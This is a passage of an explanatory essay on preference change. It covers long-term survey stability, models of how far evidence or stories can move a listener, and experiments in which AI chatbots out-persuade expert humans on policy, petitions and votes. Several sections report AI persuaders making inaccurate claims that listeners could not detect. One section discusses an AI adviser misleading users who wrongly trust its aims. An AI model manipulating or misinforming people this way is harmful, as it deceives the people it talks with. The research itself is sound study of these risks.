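One exception was views on gay rights, which changed durably while leading politicians were publicly changing theirs. Party membership, churchgoing and gun ownership also changed durably, which Kiley and Vaisey attribute partly to outside supports. For example, a new churchgoer makes friends at church, and a gun stays in the house. Confidence in the executive branch had the highest φ, but mainly because a new president took office between interviews. People who had distrusted George W. Bush and trusted Barack Obama may not have changed what they wanted from a president.

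In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) used a different statistical method and found still more stability. They analysed the three sets of people separately, which gave 536 tests. The settled-dispositions model fitted better in 71% of these, the active-updating model fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive.

Four years is a short time in a life, however. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used longer surveys from five countries, some of which had followed people for decades, and allowed each person to drift steadily in their own direction. Of 428 items, 297 best fitted this pattern of lasting change and 112 best fitted fixed baselines. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the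 disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Lersch found lasting change on most items, but the average person moved only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, which is less than 2 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25.

Edelmann and colleagues then measured how much people's answers changed. Across 609 items from seven surveys, lasting change within people typically accounted for 3% to 8% of the variation in answers, and stable differences between people for 55% to 70%. Most of the remainder, typically 22% to 37%, was short-term fluctuation and measurement error. When Americans were asked whether government should do more or leave things to private business, their answers varied a good deal from one interview to the next but showed almost no lasting change. This is roughly what one would expect if people improvise around a baseline, and it supports the objection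 to the incoherence argument, since people are easy to shift a little but then shift back.

These surveys recorded ordinary life, in which people hear plenty of arguments but seldom face a patient and skilful persuader who is working on them in particular. They show how rarely adults change under normal conditions, but not how much a better persuader would achieve. Kiley and Vaisey's φ also can't detect a shift in which everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, because the constant in the equation would absorb it. Sam Altman worries about this sort of change when he imagines one AI model subtly convincing the whole world. The 2021 analysis partly fills this gap. A statistical model with no overall movement of opinion fitted acceptably in 83% of the tests, so large common shifts were rare in those years.

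### Conviction and resistance

Psychologists call an attitude strong if it lasts, withstands attack and guides what a person thinks and does. Since this definition already includes resistance to persuasion, predicting resistance requires something else that can be measured beforehand. Certainty, personal importance and knowledge of the subject all predict it to some extent. Moral conviction, which the psychologist Linda Skitka measures by asking how closely a view is tied to a person's sense of right and wrong, seems to predict resistance beyond what those factors explain. In one experiment by her group, people who opposed torture on moral grounds yielded less to a majority that favoured it than people who opposed it just as firmly for other reasons. If Marta thinks selling her grandfather's land would be wrong, and not merely sad, the neighbour and the friend will both find it harder to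 change her mind.

Predictions about individuals are much weaker. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion with their reasons, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) studied more than 20,000 of these discussions. Most posters did not change their view, although they had asked for the challenge, and after five rounds with the same challenger they almost never did. The researchers also tried to predict from the original post alone who was open to persuasion. Human judges did no better than guessing. Given one poster who changed their view and one who didn't, the best statistical model would correctly identify which was which about 54% of the time.

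A current language model might well predict who will change their mind better than a 2016 model that relied on wording and style. Oddly, Tan and colleagues found that posters who later changed their minds had written with more self-confidence, better organisation and less intense language, so sounding sure evidently doesn't mean that a person is hard to persuade.

### Four tests for a real change

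Suppose an AI has talked with Marta all winter, and she now says she no longer minds whether the land stays in the family. An observer could test whether a settled preference has really changed by checking whether her new view lasts, whether she acts on it even when she has to give something up, whether she keeps it after hearing counterarguments, and whether she endorses it on reflection.

The obvious start is to ask Marta again in a year, but a single follow-up can badly mislead. In the abortion example, 57% of the people who had changed their answer gave the new one again two years later. Random answering alone would have produced 50%, so the result doesn't show that most of them had changed their minds lastingly. Researchers need a comparison group or several follow-ups. Circumstances can also preserve a choice after the preference behind it has gone. If Marta has sold, she will still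 be living in town next year whatever she wants. And a change that fades may have been real, if something else has since changed her mind.

Choices that require a sacrifice are harder to fake than survey answers. Before the winter, Marta would have accepted a bid only if it added 23 points to the value of selling. If she now values the farm's survival at 60, she should accept the market price and even a little less. But a small change in preference can be enough to lead to such a choice, as it perhaps was when Rob Wiblin decided to have a child. People also make sacrifices because others are watching, which is compliance if they would stop when unobserved. Conversely, Marta might sincerely have stopped caring about the land and still turn down a fair bid, because she can't face the packing or thinks some things should not have a price.

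To test whether her new view survives counterargument, someone, ideally as skilled as the AI, has to make the best case for her old one. If she keeps the new view, she may have good reasons, or the AI may have taught her to distrust anyone who disagrees. She may abandon it because it was shallow, or because the second speaker was cleverer or spoke last. A challenger who brings new facts about the wells would test her estimate of the farm's chances, and could persuade her to keep the farm without changing what she wants.

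Marta endorses her change on reflection if she is still glad of it once she knows exactly how it happened. This check would also expose forged well records, but it is a poor guide to whether a preference has changed at all. A heroin user may have a strong and durable preference for heroin and wish he didn't. Endorsement also doesn't prove that nothing is wrong with the change, because a deep enough change alters the standards by which a person judges it, as with Paul's vampires, who are all delighted to be vampires. An observer could instead ask Marta, before the winter begins, whether she would accept what is going to happen to her. She would probably say no, but so might many people who were later grateful to have changed their minds.

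## How far information can move a careful listener

The neighbour with the well records got Marta to sell by showing her evidence. Economists have worked out how often a speaker can persuade an ideally careful listener with evidence. This listener knows what the speaker wants and how he chose his evidence, and she revises her beliefs exactly as much as the evidence warrants. Nobody is quite this careful, but the ideal case gives a limit to compare real people against.

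### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard model comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The judge considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Both start out believing there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but he must report the result in full.

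If he doesn't investigate, the judge always acquits. If his investigation reveals the truth every time, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He can double that with a blunter investigation, which always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty but also does so for three in every seven innocent defendants. Here is what happens to 100 defendants:

| | Result points to guilt | Result clears the defendant |
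|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the judge applies Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

chance of guilt = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

That is just enough, so she convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. The investigation doesn't help her. She would have been right about 70 defendants if she had acquitted everyone, and she is still right about 70, the 30 guilty ones she convicts and the 40 innocent ones she acquits.

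The prosecutor can't get the judge to convict more than 60% of the time, because the average of the judge's possible later beliefs has to equal her present belief. She has a 60% chance of ending up with a 0.5 probability of guilt and a 40% chance of ending up with 0, which averages 0.3. If she expected the investigation to leave her surer of guilt on average, she would already have reason to be surer. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule places no other restriction on the beliefs a speaker can produce by choosing the evidence.

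### Prior divided by threshold

The same reasoning gives a limit for any choice that depends on whether one thing is true. Say the listener starts with belief p, usually called her prior, and acts once her belief reaches a higher threshold t. Let s be the chance that the speaker succeeds. Her belief is at least t when he succeeds and at least 0 when he fails, so

p ≥ s × t + (1 − s) × 0, and therefore s ≤ p / t.

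For the judge, this limit is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. The prosecutor reaches it because his investigation leaves her exactly at the threshold when she convicts and certain that the defendant is innocent when she acquits.

Suppose the danger to Marta's farm is now flooding, which she thinks has a 30% chance of ruining it. As before, she rates a surviving farm at 100, a ruined one at 10 and the house in town at 50. She will sell once she thinks the chance of a flood is at least 56%, so the best evidence policy succeeds 0.3 / 0.56, or 54%, of the time. If she liked the house less, she would need to be surer of a flood before moving there:

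| How she rates the house in town | Chance of a flood at which she sells | Best possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 40% | 75% |
| 50 | 56% | 54% |
| 19 | 90% | 33% |
| 5 | She never sells | 0% |

To succeed a third of the time with the Marta who needs to be 90% sure, the speaker has to arrange a survey that always warns of a coming flood and gives a false alarm on only one safe farm in 21. The Marta in the last row would rather stay on a ruined farm than live in town, so no evidence about flooding will make her sell.

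The limit p / t doesn't depend on the speaker's intelligence or eloquence, and lying can't raise it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication would let a speaker do better with such a listener, because she allows for how often he would lie or leave things out. When Marta needs to be 90% sure, the limit is one in three for both a superhuman speaker and a human one.

That limit is an average over everything that might be true, weighted by how likely the listener thinks each possibility is. If the farm really will flood, the survey always persuades her. If her 30% estimate is wrong and 80% of farms like hers flood, the same survey will produce a warning 81% of the time. A speaker who is right about something the listener thinks unlikely can therefore succeed much more often than the listener would have predicted. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous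 priors*, extend the model to speakers and listeners who start out disagreeing.

Whether a speaker reaches the limit also depends on skill. If the best survey anyone can carry out is right 70% of the time, a warning raises Marta's belief only from 30% to 50%, and she never reaches 90%. Someone who could build a better flood model might get her there. A speaker also needs to know the threshold. If the judge requires 55% certainty, a prosecutor who aims at 50% gets no convictions. Robertson similarly finds that a prosecutor can't persuade a judge who dislikes losses more than she likes equal gains if he underestimates this aversion. The prosecutor could aim at 60% to be safe, but his conviction rate would then fall from 60% to 50%. An AI that knew its listener unusually well could do without most of that safety margin.

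The model requires the speaker to report everything, but its result can hold without that duty. Some speakers do have such a duty. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and leading medical journals require researchers to register a trial before it begins. The neighbour who showed Marta only the ten driest of his thirty years had no such obligation. But if she had known that he had records for the other twenty and wanted her to sell, she would have assumed that those years were wetter. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, consider a speaker who runs tests in private and discloses only the results he likes, to a listener who can check those results but doesn't know how many tests he could have run. Under general conditions, he does exactly as well as a speaker who has to report everything.

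### Claims that nobody can check

A listener often has only the speaker's word to go on. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning that the speaker can say anything without penalty, whatever he knows. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a careful listener can then learn at most which of several ranges the truth lies in. The further apart the speaker's and listener's interests are, the less the speaker can convey.

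In the simplest case, Marta owns land, and a land agent knows the share, m, that she would do best to sell. She knows only that m is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. She wants to sell exactly m, but the agent earns a commission and wants her to sell m + b, where b is his bias. Each of them loses the square of the difference between the share she sells and the share they want her to sell. If she took his figures at face value, he would add b to every one. If she then subtracted b, he would add more, so exact figures are useless to her.

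He may still be able to tell her truthfully whether to sell "a little" or "a lot". Let c be the dividing line. When he says "a little", she knows that m is between 0 and c, and sells the midpoint, c/2. When he says "a lot", she sells (1 + c)/2. He has no reason to lie as long as he is indifferent between the two messages when m is exactly c, which means that his favourite outcome, c + b, has to lie halfway between her two responses:

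c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the agent wants Marta to sell 10 percentage points more of her land than is right for her. He says "a little" if the right share is below 30% and "a lot" if it is above, and she sells 15% or 65% accordingly. If the right share is exactly 30%, he would like her to sell 40%, which is 25 points from both, so he is indifferent between the two answers. As his bias grows, the range in which he says "a little" shrinks, and at a bias of 0.25 it disappears. From then on he would say "a lot" whatever the truth, so Marta ignores him. Making him more knowledgeable would change nothing, because he already knows the exact answer.

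Most speakers fall somewhere between the agent and the prosecutor. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) studies people who can lie but face consequences when they do, such as guilt or a damaged reputation.

The limit of one quarter protects Marta only if she knows about the commission. If she thought the agent had no stake in the sale, she would sell whatever share he named, and he could add his 10 points every time. Users of an AI adviser have the same problem when they can't see its aims. It can mislead them freely if they wrongly assume it is on their side, but they lose good advice if they wrongly assume it isn't.

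### Selling an interpretation

A speaker can also interpret facts the listener already knows instead of supplying new ones. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, assume that people adopt, from the explanations they have heard, the one that makes the known facts most likely.

In the main example of "Using Models to Persuade", an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. Before seeing this record, the investor thinks every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If a single rate applied to all five companies, the record implies a 57% chance that the sixth will succeed. The entrepreneur says she changed after her second failure, so only the last three companies count, which would raise the chance to 80%. The investor believes her even if her claim is false, because it makes the actual run of results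 about five times as likely as a single rate does (8.3% against 1.7%). Listeners who judge explanations this way will often prefer a story made to fit the known facts over a true account that leaves room for luck.

A story can also be too good to be true. A broker wants an investor called Pat to buy a fund. Pat thinks that 20% of such funds are good, and will buy if he becomes at least 50% sure that this is one of them. The fund had high returns last year. Pat believes that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns in any given year, so he gave high returns a 35% chance, and they raise his belief to 43%. If the broker says that only good funds ever have high returns, Pat won't accept it, because high returns would then have had only a 20% chance, and his own view explains them better. The best story that Pat will accept gets him to 57%, which is enough:

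highest belief a story can produce = prior / chance the listener's own view gave to the facts = 0.2 / 0.35 = 57%

The prior is again the numerator, but the broker has a large advantage over the prosecutor because he chooses his story after seeing the facts. Suppose Pat thinks low, middling and high returns are equally likely for any fund. Whichever occurs, the broker can raise Pat's belief that the fund is good to at most 0.2 / (1/3), or 60%. After a high year he can say that good funds show their quality early, and after a low year that good funds invest for the long term. Pat buys every time, whereas the broker could have succeeded at most 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%, of the time if Pat had weighed evidence as the judge does.

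This works only on a listener who is open to any story, can't think of one himself, and doesn't notice that the broker would have had a story for every result. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare such listeners to a comedy audience, who can judge a joke but couldn't have written it. Pat could protect himself by asking what the broker would have said if the year's results had been different. The economist Chiara Aina derives limits on persuasion by speakers who have to offer their interpretations before the evidence arrives, and so can't choose one to fit it.

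Thinking of a story that fits the facts is a skill, so a more intelligent speaker should be better at it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that if enough facts are ambiguous and the listener is open to any reading of them, a speaker can produce any belief that the unambiguous facts don't rule out. Speaking to listeners privately also helps, because a story has to suit what each one already thinks. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe two investors whom a broker could win over separately but not with one public pitch. Unlike a television advertisement, a chatbot that talks to each person alone can adapt its story in this way.

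A rival speaker can undo much of this. When one speaker wants to raise a belief and another wants to lower it, each can beat the other with a story that fits the facts better but moves the listener less, until the facts don't move the listener at all. Jurors who are open to any reading of the evidence then reach the verdict they would have reached without it. A rival who simply tells the truth doesn't provide enough protection. The entrepreneur can still convince an investor who is open to any story that her next company has a 99% chance of success. If the rival instead picks the best-fitting story that leads to the correct belief, she can raise the investor's estimate only to 76%.

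### Listeners who misjudge evidence

People also make mistakes in weighing evidence, but this does not always make them easier to persuade. As de Clippel and Zhang note in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), a speaker does worst with a listener who never changes her mind and best with one who adopts any belief he suggests.

Conservative listeners move only part of the way towards the correct belief. Suppose Marta gives 20% of the weight to what she already thought. Proof that a flood is coming takes her from 30% to

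0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1 = 86%,

so if she needs to be 90% sure, she won't sell even then. By the same formula, a second proof a week later would take her to 97%. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that presenting evidence in stages never helps with a perfectly Bayesian listener but often helps with a conservative one. A speaker who has all winter may therefore achieve more than one who has a single evening, with no better evidence.

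Correlation neglect, or treating repeated reports as independent, is much more dangerous. Suppose a survey produces a flood warning for every farm that will flood, but also for 95% of safe farms, so a warning means almost nothing. Marta reads sixty articles based on this one survey and takes each as separate evidence. Each article raises her odds of a flood by only about 5%, but together they take her from 30% to just over 90%, and she sells. The survey produces a warning 96.5% of the time, so this nearly always works, whereas a careful listener could be persuaded to sell at most one time in three. De Clippel and Zhang cite a proof by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin that a speaker whose listener makes this mistake can get close to everything he wants. Writing sixty articles used to be a lot of work, but a language model can reword one report sixty times in minutes.

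### Facts the listener had not thought of

Bayes' rule can't raise a belief from zero. If it has never occurred to Marta that there might be old mine workings under her fields, her prior for them is 0, and so is p / t. But if someone shows her the mining company's map, she will surely believe it. Galperti (2015) models speakers who understand more of the world than their audience and can choose whether to surprise them. He notes that Bayes' rule no longer describes how the audience responds after a surprise.

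Intelligence matters most obviously here. An AI that had read every geological survey in the country might find true and checkable facts that nobody in the valley knew, and we can't work out from the formula how many such facts there are. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats producing persuasive messages as a computation, which takes resources whether a brain or a machine does it. More computing power could therefore make persuasive messages easier to find. But it can't change whether there is a mine under Marta's farm, and if there isn't one, the speaker has to find some other fact or deceive her.

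A clever speaker might also start by changing the beliefs a listener uses to interpret evidence, such as whom she trusts. In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia discuss the 2018 Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified. After the hearing, the share of Americans who were unsure whom to believe fell from 42% to 22%, but 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. Even perfectly rational people can move further apart after seeing the same evidence if they disagree about how reliable its source is.

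Freeborn and his co-authors looked at 3,051 discussions from the same ChangeMyView collection that Tan and colleagues studied. Replies that conceded a point were the most likely to accompany a change of view, while replies that used logic and evidence were slightly less likely than others to do so. This is weak evidence about what causes people to change their minds, because a language model labelled the replies with little human checking, and people may concede more on topics where minds are easier to change.

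### Wants stay fixed

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the speaker can't change the listener's payoffs, so the judge cares about justice as much after the investigation as before it. In a later review, Kamenica (2019) lists three ways to influence what people do (giving them incentives, making the act easier, and giving them information), but doesn't include changing what they basically want.

Changing what Marta wants would change the threshold. When her friend lowered the value she placed on the farm's survival from 100 to 60, the chance of a flood at which she would sell fell from 56% to 20%. She already thought the chance was 30%, so she would now sell without new evidence about the river. If her old want rested on a belief, as it did with her grandfather's letter, the friend could change it only by changing that belief, and the limits on information would still apply. But if the want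 was basic, p / t does not limit how far the friend could lower t.

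## What AI has moved in experiments

The formulas describe a careful listener, so researchers have to test how careful real listeners are and how much better an AI is than a person at finding facts that move them. In early tests, AI had no advantage. A 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that, in this meta-analysis, AI and human communicators did about equally well at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI did worse at changing intentions. Few of those experiments can have used a modern chatbot, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022.

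### AI against expert persuaders

The most demanding comparison so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the University of Oxford. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run from October 2025 to May 2026, with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 typed conversations.

In the first three experiments, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions. They then talked for a median of 14 minutes with a persuader, without being told whether it was a human or an AI, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and all had instructions to argue by giving information.

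The best persuaders in each group of human experts won prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also voted to use the policy positions they expected to argue best, and got about eight hours of paid research time. The table shows each group's average persuasive effect and AI's lead over that group, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
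| 19 professional canvassers, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved people by 13 to 14 points, depending on the experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for individual humans who could match it and found none. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. These individual estimates are rough, because most persuaders held only 8 to 25 conversations and the statistical model pulls each estimate towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16 if every human had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

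By 2026, AI was more persuasive than the best humans in typed conversations between strangers. Its lead was about 4 or 5 points on a 100-point scale, which made it far more effective than a champion debater, though it influenced people in the same kind of way.

Coaching the debaters did little to close the gap. In two four-hour sessions, they could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their past conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, an increase that could easily have been due to chance.

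### Speed, length and the number of claims

Making the AI's replies shorter and slower reduced its lead much more than coaching the humans did. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders match the debaters' approximate length and response time. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of about 1.7 either way.

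The restriction cut checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Listeners rated the slower AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell about half as much, which suggests that the restriction made the AI less informative more than it made it less likable.

Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship is logarithmic, so an increase from 10 claims to 20 is associated with about the same gain as an increase from 20 to 40. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75% of the variation. Listeners seemed nearly unable to tell when a persuader was getting things wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only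 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The slowed-down AI is good evidence that volume or speed matters, because the researchers assigned it at random. The evidence that the number of claims matters is weaker, since longer messages differ from short ones in other ways too. No one knows why more claims would persuade more. Each one might add a little evidence, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a given listener cares about. Listeners might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If so, people could learn to resist, because a long list is very weak evidence of a strong case once you know that an AI can write one for either side in a second.

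The claims mechanism first appeared in a larger study a year earlier, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 19 AI models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use the non-judgemental listening that some canvassers practise, moved people less than those given the basic instruction.

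About 81% of the claims in that study were accurate, but the most persuasive set-ups tended to be the least accurate. When OpenAI's GPT-4o (March 2025 version) was instructed to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to explain the added persuasion, since telling one model to make up facts increased its false claims but not its persuasiveness. Accuracy probably fell because a model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes runs short of true ones.

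### Bigger models, better training and personal details

The 2025 study's comparison of models is its most useful evidence about how persuasive future AI will be. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model went with a gain of about 1.6 points. If that continued, another 10 points would require more than a millionfold increase.

The training that shapes a model's behavior after its initial training can matter more than its size. Two versions of GPT-4o, about equal in size and seven months apart, differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also built a second model to predict how far each reply would move the listener. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to move the listener most. This raised the effect of a small model, which almost anyone could run, from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive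 as the older GPT-4o.

Combining the best model, prompt, training and personal information would move people by an estimated 15.9 points on average and 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. The newer models in the 2026 expert study moved people by 13 to 14 points. This is only weak evidence that persuasive power has levelled off, because the two studies used different issues, but it doesn't look like the start of a steep rise either. The expert study also ended in May 2026, before the current generation of models.

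In two studies, personal information gave AI less of a persuasive advantage than many people expect. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, point out that campaigns have always found it laborious to profile individuals and write for each one, and that language models may remove this obstacle. But in the 19-model study, giving the AI the listener's starting opinion and reasons, or training it on details such as age and party, added only 0.4 points on average and never as much as 1. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

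In the larger study, by contrast, the same models were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. In conversation, the AI adapts to what the listener has just said, so some of what people mean by personalisation may already be happening without a profile. All these experiments also used fairly thin profiles. None gave the AI ten years of someone's private messages, the scenario in the argument from incoherent preferences.

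### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from the expert study to a follow-up survey and added the results in a revision of the paper. For the three experiments on attitudes, 2,782 people answered, about two-thirds of the original listeners. They answered five to ten months after their conversations, with a median of ten months.

| | Just after the conversation | At the follow-up | Range of uncertainty at the follow-up |
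|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders' effect | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

By the following summer, about six-sevenths of AI's effect had faded, though it was still larger than the humans' effect, which was too small to detect. A listener who had moved from 50 to 63 on the day would typically have fallen back to about 52, apart from any ordinary drift in their views.

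Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting months is hard to explain as people telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. That is a fair defence of the 1.9 points that lasted. But the 11 points that faded could include some polite answers as well as real changes of mind that wore off, and the follow-up can't separate the two.

The study's most dramatic figure comes from people who opposed the policy position at the start. After a conversation of about 15 minutes, 48% of those who talked to an AI supported the position, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans. Because the effect faded, the 48% doesn't show how many people changed their minds lastingly.

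The 48% is best read as the share of opponents who gave a supportive answer minutes after a one-sided conversation. Any rating above the midpoint counts as support, so someone who goes from 40 to 55 is a convert. If that person kept a seventh of the shift, as AI's listeners did on average, they would be at about 42 ten months later and opposed again. Someone who began at 49 might remain supportive. Because ratings drift, some of the 48% would probably have crossed the midpoint without any persuasion, so the comparison with human persuaders is more informative than the percentage.

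An average effect of 1.9 points might mean that nearly everyone moved by about 2 points, or that one person in twenty moved by 38 and stayed there. The difference matters to anyone who worries about being "one-shotted", but they can't tell from the published averages which of these happened.

Shorter follow-ups found that more of the effect remained. In the 19-model study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect was left after one month. The one-month and ten-month results come from different models and issues, so they shouldn't be plotted as a single curve, but they are consistent with a steady return towards people's old views. Such a return would also fit the long-running surveys in which most people's answers fluctuate around a baseline.

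Nobody yet knows what happens when someone has such conversations every week. The effects might add up, or each might only replace the last before it fades. If they add up, ten conversations that each leave a 2-point shift would move a person 20 points, which is much more serious than a single 2-point shift.

### Petitions and donations

All the results described so far are ratings. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to do something. They had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. Signing meant entering a name and email address and agreeing to receive updates from the campaign. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and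 19.7 in the second.

Surprisingly, the AI's effect on people's attitudes was only weakly related to its effect on whether they signed a petition. In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best at raising support for the petition and the worst at getting people to sign it, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was only 0.18 across the strategies, and 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment.

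These correlations are limited evidence. With eight strategies, only a correlation above about 0.7 could be distinguished from chance, and the strategies were all similarly good at getting signatures, which left little variation to explain. The correlations also compare strategies rather than people, so they don't show that the attitudes of the people who signed stayed the same.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who had supported it but had not yet acted. Prompting people to act on views they already hold, which political scientists call mobilisation, does not require changing their preferences.

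In the expert study's fourth experiment, 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Others first talked to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. The AI increased both the share of people who gave anything and the amount that donors gave.

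About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people a new £1 and asked again. They detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers. The AI's listeners gave 1.4 pence more than the canvassers', with an uncertainty range of 2.2 pence less to 5 pence more, so a small lasting difference is still possible.

This hardly matters to the charity, which already has the first donation. But the second £1 is better evidence about preferences than the first. If talking to the AI had made people care lastingly more about Save the Children, relative to keeping the money, the effect should have shown up when they had another pound to give away.

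### Which views held firm

Most of these experiments used issues on which people had no particular reason to have made up their minds. In the expert study, the debaters even chose the ten policy positions themselves, picking those they thought would be easiest to argue. Presidential elections are a better test of whether AI can shift views people have held for some time.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each voter to a chatbot arguing for one of two opposing candidates, then compared the two groups on a 100-point scale of preference between the two candidates. The groups ended up 2.9 points apart two months before the 2024 American election, and about 10 points apart before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing in opposite directions, so the effect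 of either one was smaller.

Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that in the American conversations about policy, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The larger effect is about four times that of the television-style advertisements researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than 1 percentage point, so even the American effects are large by campaign standards.

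Americans' ratings were harder to shift than Canadians' or Poles', perhaps because Americans had spent nine years forming a view of Trump. In the American experiment, a statistical model based mainly on people's starting ratings explained 94% of the variation in their final ones, compared with 79% in Canada and Poland. That is partly because the Americans' starting ratings were further apart. The experiments were not designed to compare countries, so nobody has shown that familiarity with Trump is the reason for the difference.

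Facts mattered for voters too. When the researchers told the chatbots not to use facts or evidence, the gap between the two groups fell from 10 points to about 4 in Canada and about 2 in Poland.

Strong opinions on a less familiar subject were much easier to change. Before Massachusetts voted on legalising psychedelic drugs in 2024, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue with about 500 residents. Strong opponents moved 15 points towards voting yes relative to a control group, while strong supporters moved between 5 and 6 points towards voting no. Because there were only 99 strong opponents, their shift could be anywhere from 6 to 24 points, but even 6 is more than the Harris chatbot moved Trump voters.

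On related questions, the strong opponents had become 17 points more favourable to legalising psychedelics and 8 points more favourable to legalising drugs in general. Their views on cannabis, which they had probably heard much more about, did not detectably change. People might answer this way if they had learned something about one drug and their broader attitude to drugs had only partly changed.

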